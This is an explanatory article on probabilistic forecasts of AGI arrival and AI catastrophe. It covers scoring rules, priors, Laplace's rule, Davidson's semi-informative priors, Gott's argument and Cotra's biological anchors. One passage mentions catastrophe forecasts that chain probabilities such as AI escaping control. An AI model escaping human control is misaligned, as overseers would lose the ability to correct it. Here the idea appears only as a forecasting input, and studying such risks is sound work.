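# Probabilistic forecasts of far-future AI outcomes and how rigorous they are

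## What these forecasts are and the terms they use

Probabilistic forecasts of far-future AI outcomes give the probability that some development in artificial intelligence will happen by a given date, which may be years or decades away. An arrival forecast assigns probabilities to the dates when a specified capability might first exist. The capability is usually some version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. A catastrophe forecast gives the probability that AI will cause a specified disaster by a given date. People in the field call this probability p(doom).

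Arrival forecasts go back decades. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would come in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that forecasting models now shape expectations in research, industry and government, although the methods behind them are still immature.

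### Why both kinds are hard to pin down

AGI might arrive next year, in 2300 or never, and a forecast of its arrival date has to allow for all of these. Researchers even disagree about whether it has already arrived. When the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, 22.3% said that AGI already exists and 3.9% said that nobody can build it, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). A forecaster who answers "2040" therefore conveys little without also giving the probability that AGI arrives later and the probability that it never does.

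A catastrophe forecast needs an event, a deadline and a list of conditions, but public statements often lack one of them. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several such statements. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and named no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures are not directly comparable. Converting Williams's 70% into an overall risk, for instance, requires estimating how likely regulation or a coordinated slowdown is, and what the risk would be if either happened.

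Forecasts also differ in what they count as a disaster. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* describes a survey of 272 experts that defined catastrophe as mass casualties or losses above $100 billion by 2030. The survey estimated a 21.5% chance of harm on that scale from AI that acquires dangerous capabilities. A single severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage, so the 21.5% estimate is almost no evidence about the risk of extinction.

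Extinction forecasts have a further defect, which shows up in the way forecasters keep score. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For N forecasts with probabilities p and outcomes o:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. A related test is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the events to which someone gives 10%, one in ten should happen. Both tests need many resolved cases, but human extinction can happen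 at most once, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it did. Any extinction forecast that gets scored will therefore have an outcome of 0, so a forecast of 0% will score best, however large the danger was.

Arrival forecasts do not have this problem, since people will normally be around to see whether the date was right. But most cannot be checked yet, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

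### Medians, means and tails

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible value of an unknown quantity. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave one for the date when AI could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. The AI Futures Project reports his 10th percentile as mid-2027, his 50th as mid-2032 and his 90th as 2085. The 50th percentile is the median, so Lifland thought the event was as likely to happen before mid-2032 as after it. The span from the 10th percentile to the 90th is an 80% interval, with a 10% probability that the date falls before it and a 10% probability that it falls after. Lifland's interval is very lopsided, extending five years before the median and more than fifty years after it.

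Part of the reason is how the model is built. The AI Futures Project told a reader that growth in computing power and research staff slows in the model's later years, which spreads late arrivals over many years.

The mean is the average of all possible values, each weighted by its probability, and an arrival date may not have a finite one. If "never" has any probability at all, the mean wait is infinite. The median stays finite as long as more than half of the probability falls on actual dates. A heavy tail, in which probability falls very slowly as values become more extreme, can also make the mean infinite, even if "never" has zero probability. For example, suppose the chance that the wait exceeds t years is 1/t, for every t of one year or more. The median wait is two years, but the mean depends mostly on where the analyst caps the wait. It is 5.6 years if every wait above 100 years counts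 as exactly 100, 10.2 years if the cap is 10,000 years, and infinite if there is no cap.

The mean of a set of probability forecasts always exists, but it can be far from the median. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016, asks for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, without giving a deadline. In the 2023 round the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the newest round, for which AI Impacts collected answers in December 2024, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial publication Portfolio. A minority with very high answers accounts for the gap. A quarter of the respondents said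 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more, according to the quartiles that Hanania takes from the survey in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*.

### Priors and how evidence changes them

A prior is the distribution that a forecaster holds before taking some piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the distribution that results afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

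P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(E) is the overall chance of seeing the evidence, whether or not H is true.

For example, METR, a research nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reported on November 5, 2026, that progress at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as its historical pace, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive distribution had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

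Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster puts 10% on a "fast" world and 90% on a "slow" one. She would expect a report like METR's 30% of the time in the fast world and 1% of the time in the slow one. The overall chance of the report is 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.039. Seeing it raises her probability for the fast world from 10% to a posterior of 0.030 / 0.039, or about 77%.

Nearly all of that change comes from the 1% figure. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the published report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and one sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much". With the same prior, a reader who thinks a slow world would produce such a report 10% of the time, through error or selective data, arrives at 0.03 / 0.12, or 25%.

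Forecasters often base the prior on a reference class, the set of past cases from which they take a base rate. The choice of class can determine the forecast before any evidence comes in. The AI Futures Project concedes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. Used as a base rate, that record is strong evidence against AI revenue growing until it makes up most of the world economy. The project then argues that AI may be an exception, because in principle AI can do everything. The dispute is over whether AI belongs in the class, and counting past cases will not resolve it.

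No probability distribution can give equal weight to every year in an endless future, as a forecaster might want to do when no reference class seems to fit. Any fixed weight above zero would add up to more than one, and a weight of zero would add up to zero. Statisticians call this kind of equal weighting an improper prior.

Much of the evidence forecasters now use for these updates is reported as a time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person needs. A model's horizon is shorter at higher success rates. In May 2026, METR put the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. Experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute was surveying at the time had expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters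 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

It is debatable what a horizon measures. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can grade. He points to OpenAI's records of its own work, where the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than in extrapolations of METR's chart.

### Current arrival forecasts

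The AI Futures Project revises its forecast dates several times a year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) appeared in April, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) followed in August. The METR report prompted the November edition. The Forecasting Research Institute polls AI experts alongside superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. Metaculus is a website that pools volunteers' predictions, and its figures below come from its list of AGI questions as it stood on July 26, 2026. AI Impacts published its newest survey in September 2026, more than eighteen months after collecting the answers.

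| Forecast | What has to arrive | Date or probability | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder: an AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Median mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Unclear whether the dates allow for deliberate slowdowns |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 (Halstead) | Progress goes as fast as is technically feasible |
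| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | Likely during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
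| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AGI: beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | The question's own resolution rules |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system", a stronger standard | October 2032 | The question's own resolution rules |
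| AI Impacts survey, figures from Portfolio | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 | Science continues undisrupted (wording of the 2023 round) |
| AI Impacts survey, figures from Portfolio | Every occupation is open to automation | 50% by 2098 | As above |

### How much of the spread comes from definitions and conditions

The AI Impacts survey is the clearest example of how a question's wording can affect a forecast. Its respondents came from one pool of researchers, yet the date they forecast for automating every occupation is 56 years later than the date for every task. This seems inconsistent, since an occupation consists of tasks. Sarma and colleagues explain a similar gap in the previous round, 2047 against 2116, by saying that the occupation question requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the question asks when occupations could be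 automated, so deployment cannot explain the gap. The researchers who ran the survey say the cause is unclear, according to Portfolio. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that the task date is reported far more widely than the occupation date.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024), which reports the 2023 round, also makes its forecasts conditional, but the condition is easy to miss because it is in an opening clause. The headline dates apply only "if science continues undisrupted", so they don't cover futures in which a war or a ban on large training runs disrupts it.

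Conditions matter just as much for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Its 2050 median applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gives 80%. Multiplying through gives a rough unconditional forecast. The panel's conditional quartiles are 2039 and 2065, so AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The date by which arrival is more likely than not then falls in the late 2050s, if probability accrues evenly between the last two dates. (The sum combines the medians of separate answers, so it need not match any one expert's view.)

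The panel's question also resolves when more than half of the panellists agree that AGI exists, so it is partly a forecast of what panellists will say. The Institute had to reword another of the panel's results for a similar reason. It had first presented the result as a plain probability, but critics pointed out that experts had estimated what share of the panel would choose a given description of AI in 2030. *Introducing LEAP* records the correction.

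The AI Futures Project's conditions have the opposite effect. In August the project decided to forecast what would happen without government interference, and admitted that some of its members had been doing this already while others had been forecasting what would actually happen. The two can differ substantially. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that would rule out 2027, her overall probability is 45%, so the milestone goes from likely to unlikely even though her view of the technology is the same.

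Still, different definitions don't fully explain the differences in the table. Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to beat the best experts, a harder standard than the Institute's AGI, which has to beat the 90th-percentile professional. Yet the forecast date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI is two decades earlier. The Institute's cost limit and its vote among panellists may explain a few years of the gap, and its survey closed six months before the METR report, but a gap this large suggests that the forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve.

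People forecasting the same milestone also disagree. In April, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for the Automated Coder were two years apart, although they were working with the same model. After reading the November update, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which the update calls likely, was somewhat under 50%. Sarma and colleagues report more broadly that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

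### The parts of a forecast

Such disagreements can come from how a forecast is built. A forecast starts from a prior, which is hard to choose for an event that has never happened. Many models of when human-level AI will arrive add an estimate of the computing power it would need. Others extend a growth curve, and some of these curves reach infinity on a fixed date, so it matters whether the data are good enough to distinguish one curve from another. Catastrophe forecasts more often multiply a chain of conditional probabilities: that AI of a certain power arrives, that it escapes control if it does, and so on up to the disaster. Both kinds of forecast may depend heavily on the tails of their probability distributions.

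These forecasts rely on expert judgement at every stage, including inside the models. The AI Futures Project bases only some of its model's parameter values on data and describes the rest as intuitive guesses. The group also adjusts the model's results. In August the model gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030, and Halstead cut this to 60% because the model seemed overconfident to him. A model's structure can matter more than the data or the adjustments. When the group rebuilt its model in December 2025, its median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later, mostly because it modelled automated research differently and less because of new evidence about AI.

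## Choosing a prior for an event that has never happened

By most definitions, nobody has built AGI, so forecasters cannot estimate its yearly probability from how often it has happened. A common starting point is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far.

### Laplace's rule of succession

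For AI, the rule treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown probability p of producing AGI, and gives every value of p between 0 and 1 equal weight. For a known p, the chance of n failures in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of p gives 1/(n + 1). By the same step, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the chance of n + m failures by the chance of n gives the chance of m more failures once n have happened:

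P(no success in m more years) = (n + 1) / (n + 1 + m)

With m = 1, this is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). It is one in five after three failures and one in a hundred after 98.

Most accounts date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth in 1956. If the 70 years since then all count as failures, the rule gives AGI a chance of 1/72 next year. Its chance within 20 years is 1 − 71/91, or 22%, and the median wait is 71 years. (Researchers who think that AGI already exists would reject the count.)

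The rule's early estimates are too high. In 1956, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), points out that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and that people knew this before AI research began. The high starting estimate also inflates today's, because only the failures since then have lowered it. The early estimates also depend on the length of a trial. For the same research, two-year trials give an 83% chance of AGI in the first decade, while one-month trials give 99%.

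### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but replaces the 50%. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much time, labour and computation have gone into AI research, and that AGI has not arrived. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The probability that person should assign to AGI is a "semi-informative" prior, based on common sense and the history of other technologies but not on how AI works or how well it performs.

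The most important input is the first-trial probability f, the chance of success on the very first trial. In Davidson's preferred version, the formula becomes:

P(no success in m more years) = (b + n) / (b + n + m), where b = 1/f − 1

The forecaster starts with one imaginary success and b imaginary failures, then adds the real failures. Laplace's rule sets f = 1/2, so b = 1. Davidson's central value for f is 1/300, so b = 299, and seventy real failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370.

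| After 70 failed years | Laplace (f = 1/2) | f = 1/300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success next year | 1/72 | 1/370 |
| Chance within 20 years | 22% | 5% |
| Median wait | 71 years | 369 years |
| Mean wait, counting every wait above 1,000 years as 1,000 | 193 years | 484 years |
| Mean wait, counting every wait above a million years as a million | 679 years | about 2,900 years |
| Mean wait, no cap | infinite | infinite |

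The mean is infinite in both columns because the chance of further failure declines so slowly. The mean wait is the sum, for m = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of the chance that the wait lasts longer than m years. This sum is 71/71 + 71/72 + 71/73 + ... under Laplace's rule and 369/369 + 369/370 + 369/371 + ... with f = 1/300, and both grow without limit. The long waits come from values of p close to zero. If p is one in a million, the expected wait is a million years, and both priors put enough weight on such values to make the mean infinite.

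Davidson's number of imaginary successes controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the yearly chance starts at 1/100, fifty failures cut it to 1/600 with a tenth of an imaginary success, to 1/150 with one, and to 1/105 with ten. Davidson finds the first update far too large and the last too small, and prefers values between a half and one. With f = 1/300, going from one imaginary success to two raises his probability of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.7%, but it changes the mean wait after 70 failures from infinite to 669 years. A setting that hardly affects the forecast for the next decade therefore determines whether the mean is finite, which is a good reason to report medians and percentiles from such a prior instead of the mean.

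The start date matters less than one might expect when f is low. With f = 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers the chance to 0.22% if every year counts equally. If each year is instead weighted by its technological progress, as Davidson does, the seven millennia before 1956 count as 139 modern years, and the chance is 3.1%.

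### Counting trials in effort instead of years

A calendar year is a crude unit for a trial, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far and, in another version, as a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. He chose percentages because he is unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort that AGI will take.

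These versions give higher probabilities because AI research has grown unusually fast, and computation has grown even faster. Davidson treats 4.3% a year, the long-run growth rate of US research staff, as typical of a research field. For AI he uses about 11%, based on the growth in published papers. A year of AI research then contains about ten trials, compared with four in a typical field.

The table gives his probabilities of AGI by the end of 2036, as seen from 2020.

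| A trial is | Low f | Central f | High f | High f, start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The central and high figures in the computation row already give half their weight to a late start, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

For an overall figure, Davidson gives each kind of trial a starting weight of 30%, and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then shifts weight away from the versions that assigned the highest probability to AGI before 2020. The result is an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His conservative settings give 1% and 5%, and his aggressive settings 18% and 35%. He says he set the weights by intuition. He also calculates that if AGI has not arrived by 2025, the central figure for 2036 falls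 from 8% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years remain.

All of these versions assume that the chance of success is the same on every trial, which is plainly false for the early years. AGI was more likely in 1970 than in 1957, when nobody had had time to do the preliminary work. Davidson tested how much this matters by supposing that AGI requires several separate achievements. He held the chance of success in the first hundred years fixed and recalculated the probability of AGI by 2036. With f = 1/300, the probability is 4.2% if AGI requires one achievement, 5.4% if it requires two, and 6.9% if it requires a hundred. The extra requirements raise the figure because they move probability from the first decades to later ones.

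This holds only if the forecaster has no idea how many achievements are still missing. If she knows that two independent achievements are missing, and that people have worked on both since 1956 without success, the chance of AGI by 2036 under Laplace's rule falls from 20% to 4%. With three missing, it is 0.8%.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the framework, raised a more basic objection. They argued that a "first trial" is not clear-cut and has no sensible probability, which makes the prior useless rather than semi-informative. This is a fair complaint about the wording, since nobody has useful intuitions about the chance of AGI in 1956. But a forecaster can choose the first-trial probability f by asking how likely a research field is to reach its central goal within a century, which is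 a hard question but a meaningful one. An answer of 25% gives f = 1/300.

### Equal weight on dates, logarithms and rates

A forecaster who distrusts all this might give every future year the same weight. Because there is no last year, this is the improper prior described earlier. It remains improper after 70 years of failure, since ruling those years out still leaves infinitely many.

She might instead spread her prior evenly over the logarithm of the time since 1956. The span from 10 to 100 years then gets the same weight as the span from 100 to 1,000, which fits her not knowing the order of magnitude. But there are infinitely many such spans, so this prior is improper too.

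The usual remedy is truncation, which means choosing a final year and giving everything after it zero probability. The weights then sum to one, but the forecast depends on the year chosen. The next table shows the chance that AGI arrives within 20 years, after 70 years without it, under three ways of spreading the weight equally.

| Equal weight on | Cut off at 2100 | Cut off at 3000 | No cut-off |
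|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 27% | 2% | undefined |
| Logarithm of time since 1956 | 35% | 9% | undefined |
| Yearly chance of success (Laplace) | 43% | 24% | 22% |

No row is a neutral choice, because equal weight on one quantity is unequal weight on another, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one row to another. Laplace's equal weight on yearly chances puts half of the starting probability on chances above 1/2, which mean expected waits of less than two years, and only 1% on chances below 1/100, which mean expected waits of more than a century. Equal weight on dates up to 3000 favors long waits, since nearly all of those dates are more than a century away.

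Truncation also means that each year without AGI raises the probability of AGI in the following year, the reverse of what happens under Laplace's rule. With equal weight on every year up to 2100, the chance of AGI next year is now 1/74. If AGI has not arrived by the start of 2099, the chance for that year is 1/2, and if it has not arrived by the start of 2100, the chance is 1. It would be strange to become more confident of success because a project kept failing, unless there was an independent reason to think it would finish by 2100.

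Davidson accordingly recommends equal weights only when there is a real end-point, a time or an amount of effort by which AGI will very probably exist. His own semi-informative priors work badly in that situation. Suppose AGI cannot arrive until developers use 10²⁰ operations of computation, and a forecaster is 90% sure that 10⁴⁰ will be enough. A semi-informative prior has such a long tail that leaving only 10% of the probability beyond 10⁴⁰ forces more than half of it below 10²³, close to the starting point. For that case he suggests spreading the probability evenly over the logarithm of the computation, with some set aside for amounts beyond the end-point.

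### Gott's argument from elapsed time

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to predict how long something will last from its age alone. The idea came to him at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. If he was seeing the Wall at a random moment in its existence, there was a 50% chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of that time. At the start of the middle half, the future is three times as long as the past, and at the end it is one third as long. So he gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. The same reasoning for the middle 95% gives a future between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past.

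By Gott's method, the 70 years without AGI would have a 95% chance of continuing for between 1.8 and 2,730 more years. The chance that they last at least m more years is 70/(70 + m), almost exactly what Laplace's rule gives, although Gott's method doesn't use trials or p. In Bayesian terms, his formula follows from an improper prior that puts equal weight on the logarithm of the total duration, plus the assumption that the present is a random moment within that duration. This assumption makes very long durations less likely, because we would be unlikely to observe one so early, and it reduces their weights just enough that all the weights can sum to one.

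The physicist Carlton Caves thinks the assumption cannot support the prediction. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), he complains that Gott dismisses the ordinary work of gathering information about a thing, assessing it critically and looking for laws that describe it. In a follow-up, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he argues that both usual derivations of the rule are flawed. He writes that the random-moment principle does lead to a version of the rule, but that this version is "essentially meaningless" and does not justify predictions from a known age.

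A statement that is true across all ages taken together need not be true at any particular age. About half of the moments picked at random from many human pregnancies will fall in the second half of the pregnancy. But a doctor who knows that a patient is eight months pregnant would not put even odds on the pregnancy lasting another eight months, because the doctor can estimate the time left from how long pregnancies usually last.

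Forecasters usually have some relevant knowledge, even about AGI, for which no such record exists. The lack of a record makes the rule tempting here, but the rule ignores that knowledge. In Davidson's example, a new building has stood for a month. Nobody should guess that it will stand for just one more, because most buildings last far longer. He thinks the rule is roughly right only for things that have already gone on much longer than anyone expected. With f = 1/300, the median wait from 1956 was 299 years, so 70 years of failure is unsurprising, and Gott's median of 70 more years is much too short by comparison.

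The argument also depends on what the random moment is drawn from. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested drawing from the people interested in AI timing instead of the years. If their number grows exponentially, half of them live within one doubling time of the end. At 11% annual growth, the rate for AI publications, the median wait is between six and seven years instead of 70. Gott's reasoning does not settle whether to count years or people.

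### Whether the reference class decides the answer

Davidson's method avoids Caves's complaint to some extent, because f is supposed to contain what the forecaster knows about similar projects. The objection then becomes that everything depends on which projects count as similar. Davidson uses four reference classes:

- Technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 successes with a median completion time of 75 years, and derives values of f from 1/3000, his lower bound, to an optimistic 1/50. He considers this class the most relevant, although a list of successes is a biased sample.
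- Transformative technologies that scientists are trying to build now. He keeps f below 1/100 here, because a higher value for each of them would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs per decade.
- Inventions that transformed work and society. If history contains two of them, f should be below 1/130.
- Notable mathematical conjectures, of which about one in 170 falls in a given year. This class has the best data and, he thinks, the least relevance.

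With the start date and the unit of trial held fixed, raising f from 1/3000 to 1/50 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 0.5% to 12%. Other reference classes would widen the range, and reviewers of the report suggested ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold. Davidson says that he chose his four classes because he could get numbers out of them, not because they were the most relevant, and that a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction. He has not tested the method on the past, though he suggests taking the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important and checking how well it would have predicted them.

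His reply is that the prior is only a starting point. A forecaster who arrives at 5% can then ask whether everything the prior leaves out, such as the abilities of current AI systems, points higher or lower. How good a reply this is depends on how strong the other evidence is, which Bayes' rule makes easy to see when probabilities are written as odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

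The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it does not. A ratio of 30 raises a prior of 0.5% to 14% and a prior of 12% to 80%, so whether AGI by 2036 is likely still depends on the reference class. A ratio of 1,000 raises the same priors to 84% and 99%, and the choice of class no longer matters much. Evidence outweighs the prior when the ratio is large compared with the gap between the priors that people might reasonably hold.

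The reply also commits anyone who accepts it. To get from Davidson's 4.6% to an even chance of AGI by 2036, a forecaster needs evidence with a combined ratio of about 21. That isn't an absurd demand. In the earlier example of METR's report, the invented numbers gave a ratio of 30 for one reader and 3 for a more sceptical one. So the argument moves from the choice of reference class to the reliability of the evidence, where there is at least something to investigate. The evidence must be new, however. Fast growth in computation is already part of the prior when trials count computation, and using it again would count it twice. (Forecasters who extrapolate trends also need a prior over the shapes a growth curve might take, and whether policy can rest on a number with no agreed reference class is a separate dispute.)

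The record of failure alone is much weaker evidence than people tend to assume. It counts against Laplace's rule, which gives 70 failures in a row a probability of 1.4%, compared with 81% for f = 1/300. But it can hardly distinguish between the values Davidson takes seriously. The probability of 70 failures is 59% if f is 1/100 and 93% if f is 1/1000, a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. Even an endless run of failures would favour 1/1000 over 1/100 by only about ten to one. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2036 cannot get that figure from the 70 years of failure. They must have thought from the start that AGI would take many centuries, or have other evidence.

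The same record has a very different effect if the forecaster allows that AGI may be impossible. Suppose she starts with 20% on AGI being impossible and 80% on Laplace's rule. After 70 failures, her probability that AGI is impossible rises to 95%, and her chance of AGI within 20 years is about 1%, compared with 22% under Laplace's rule alone. If she uses f = 1/300 instead of Laplace's rule, her probability that AGI is impossible rises only to 24%, and her chance of AGI within 20 years is 4%. With Laplace's rule, she becomes nearly certain that AGI is impossible mainly because the rule was far too optimistic about the chance of AGI in 1956.

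A forecaster who truncates a prior at 2100 gives every later year a probability of zero, and no evidence can change that, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. When a prior does extend further, its far tail is nearly as hard to correct. Rapid progress in AI is a reason to move probability from the distant future to the next few decades, but it gives little help in dividing the remaining probability between 2150, 2500 and never.

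## Estimating arrival from the computing power required

Davidson's 2021 priors deliberately leave out how AI works. A year earlier, Ajeya Cotra had written a report for Open Philanthropy based on the fact that developers improve AI largely by training it with more computation. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative model", and when a developer could afford that much. A model is transformative in her sense if running many copies of it would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody has trained one, so she based her estimate on the human brain and its evolution, which is why people call the report "biological anchors". In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the 2020 post that released it, Cotra warned that she had concentrated on the structure and had not pinned down many of the inputs.

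### Six guesses at the requirement

Cotra counts computation in arithmetic operations and estimates how much is required assuming that developers keep using the algorithms of 2020. An illustrated guide by Epoch AI gives the following medians and weights.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
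| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network, quick feedback | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network, slower feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network, very slow feedback | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by neurons since the first ones | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
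| None of these | More than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

The lifetime and evolution anchors are direct counts of operations. For evolution, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor performed as many operations per second as a nematode worm, and that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time. Her count includes only the operations of neurons. A developer repeating evolution would also have to simulate the animals' environment, so 10⁴¹ operations is a less safe upper limit than it seems.

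An initial estimate for the lifetime anchor was about 10²⁷. Cotra thought this was far too low, partly because human-made things are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The estimate would also have implied a substantial chance that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, had already used enough computation to be transformative.

The neural network anchors take more steps. Cotra assumed that the model would perform about as many operations as the brain in each "subjective second", the time a model needs to process as much data as a person does in one second. The ratio found in existing networks then gives its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Scaling laws, which relate a network's size to the data it needs, give the number of data points. The requirement is:

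training computation = operations per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × data points

The middle term, the "effective horizon length", is how much a model has to process before anyone can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. (METR's time horizon is a different quantity.) For a true-or-false question about a sentence, it might be the length of the sentence. Cotra's short horizons go up to 1,000 subjective seconds (17 minutes), medium horizons up to a million (12 days), and long horizons up to a billion (32 years). Each thousandfold step raises the median requirement about 300-fold, and she named this term as the largest source of uncertainty in the report. The genome anchor uses the same method, but with fewer parameters and with data points that each last for years, because feedback in evolution is slow.

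The medians span 13 orders of magnitude, and Cotra chose the weights by judgement. Anchors with medians up to 10³³ have 30% of the weight, and those with medians up to 3 × 10³⁴ have 60%, so the middle of her distribution is near the medium-horizon anchor.

### When supply meets the requirement

To estimate when developers could afford the required computation, Cotra projected three trends from 2025 onwards. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years and level off after falling by six orders of magnitude. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.

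As yearly factors these are about 1.4 for spending, 1.3 for price and 1.3 for algorithms. Their product is growth of roughly 2.5-fold a year in effective computation, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. At a constant rate, the time until supply meets the requirement is:

years = orders of magnitude still missing / log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. The medium-horizon anchor is 11.5 orders of magnitude higher. At 2.5-fold growth per year, closing that gap takes 11.5 / log₁₀(2.5) = 29 years, which gives 2049. Cotra's full model adds a rapid rise in spending before 2025 and the limits on growth described above. It gave about an 8% chance that the required computation would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and she rounded the median to 2050. The remaining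 22% is more than the 10% she had set aside for the possibility that the requirement exceeds every anchor, because the limits on growth keep the supply of computation from reaching the highest anchors.

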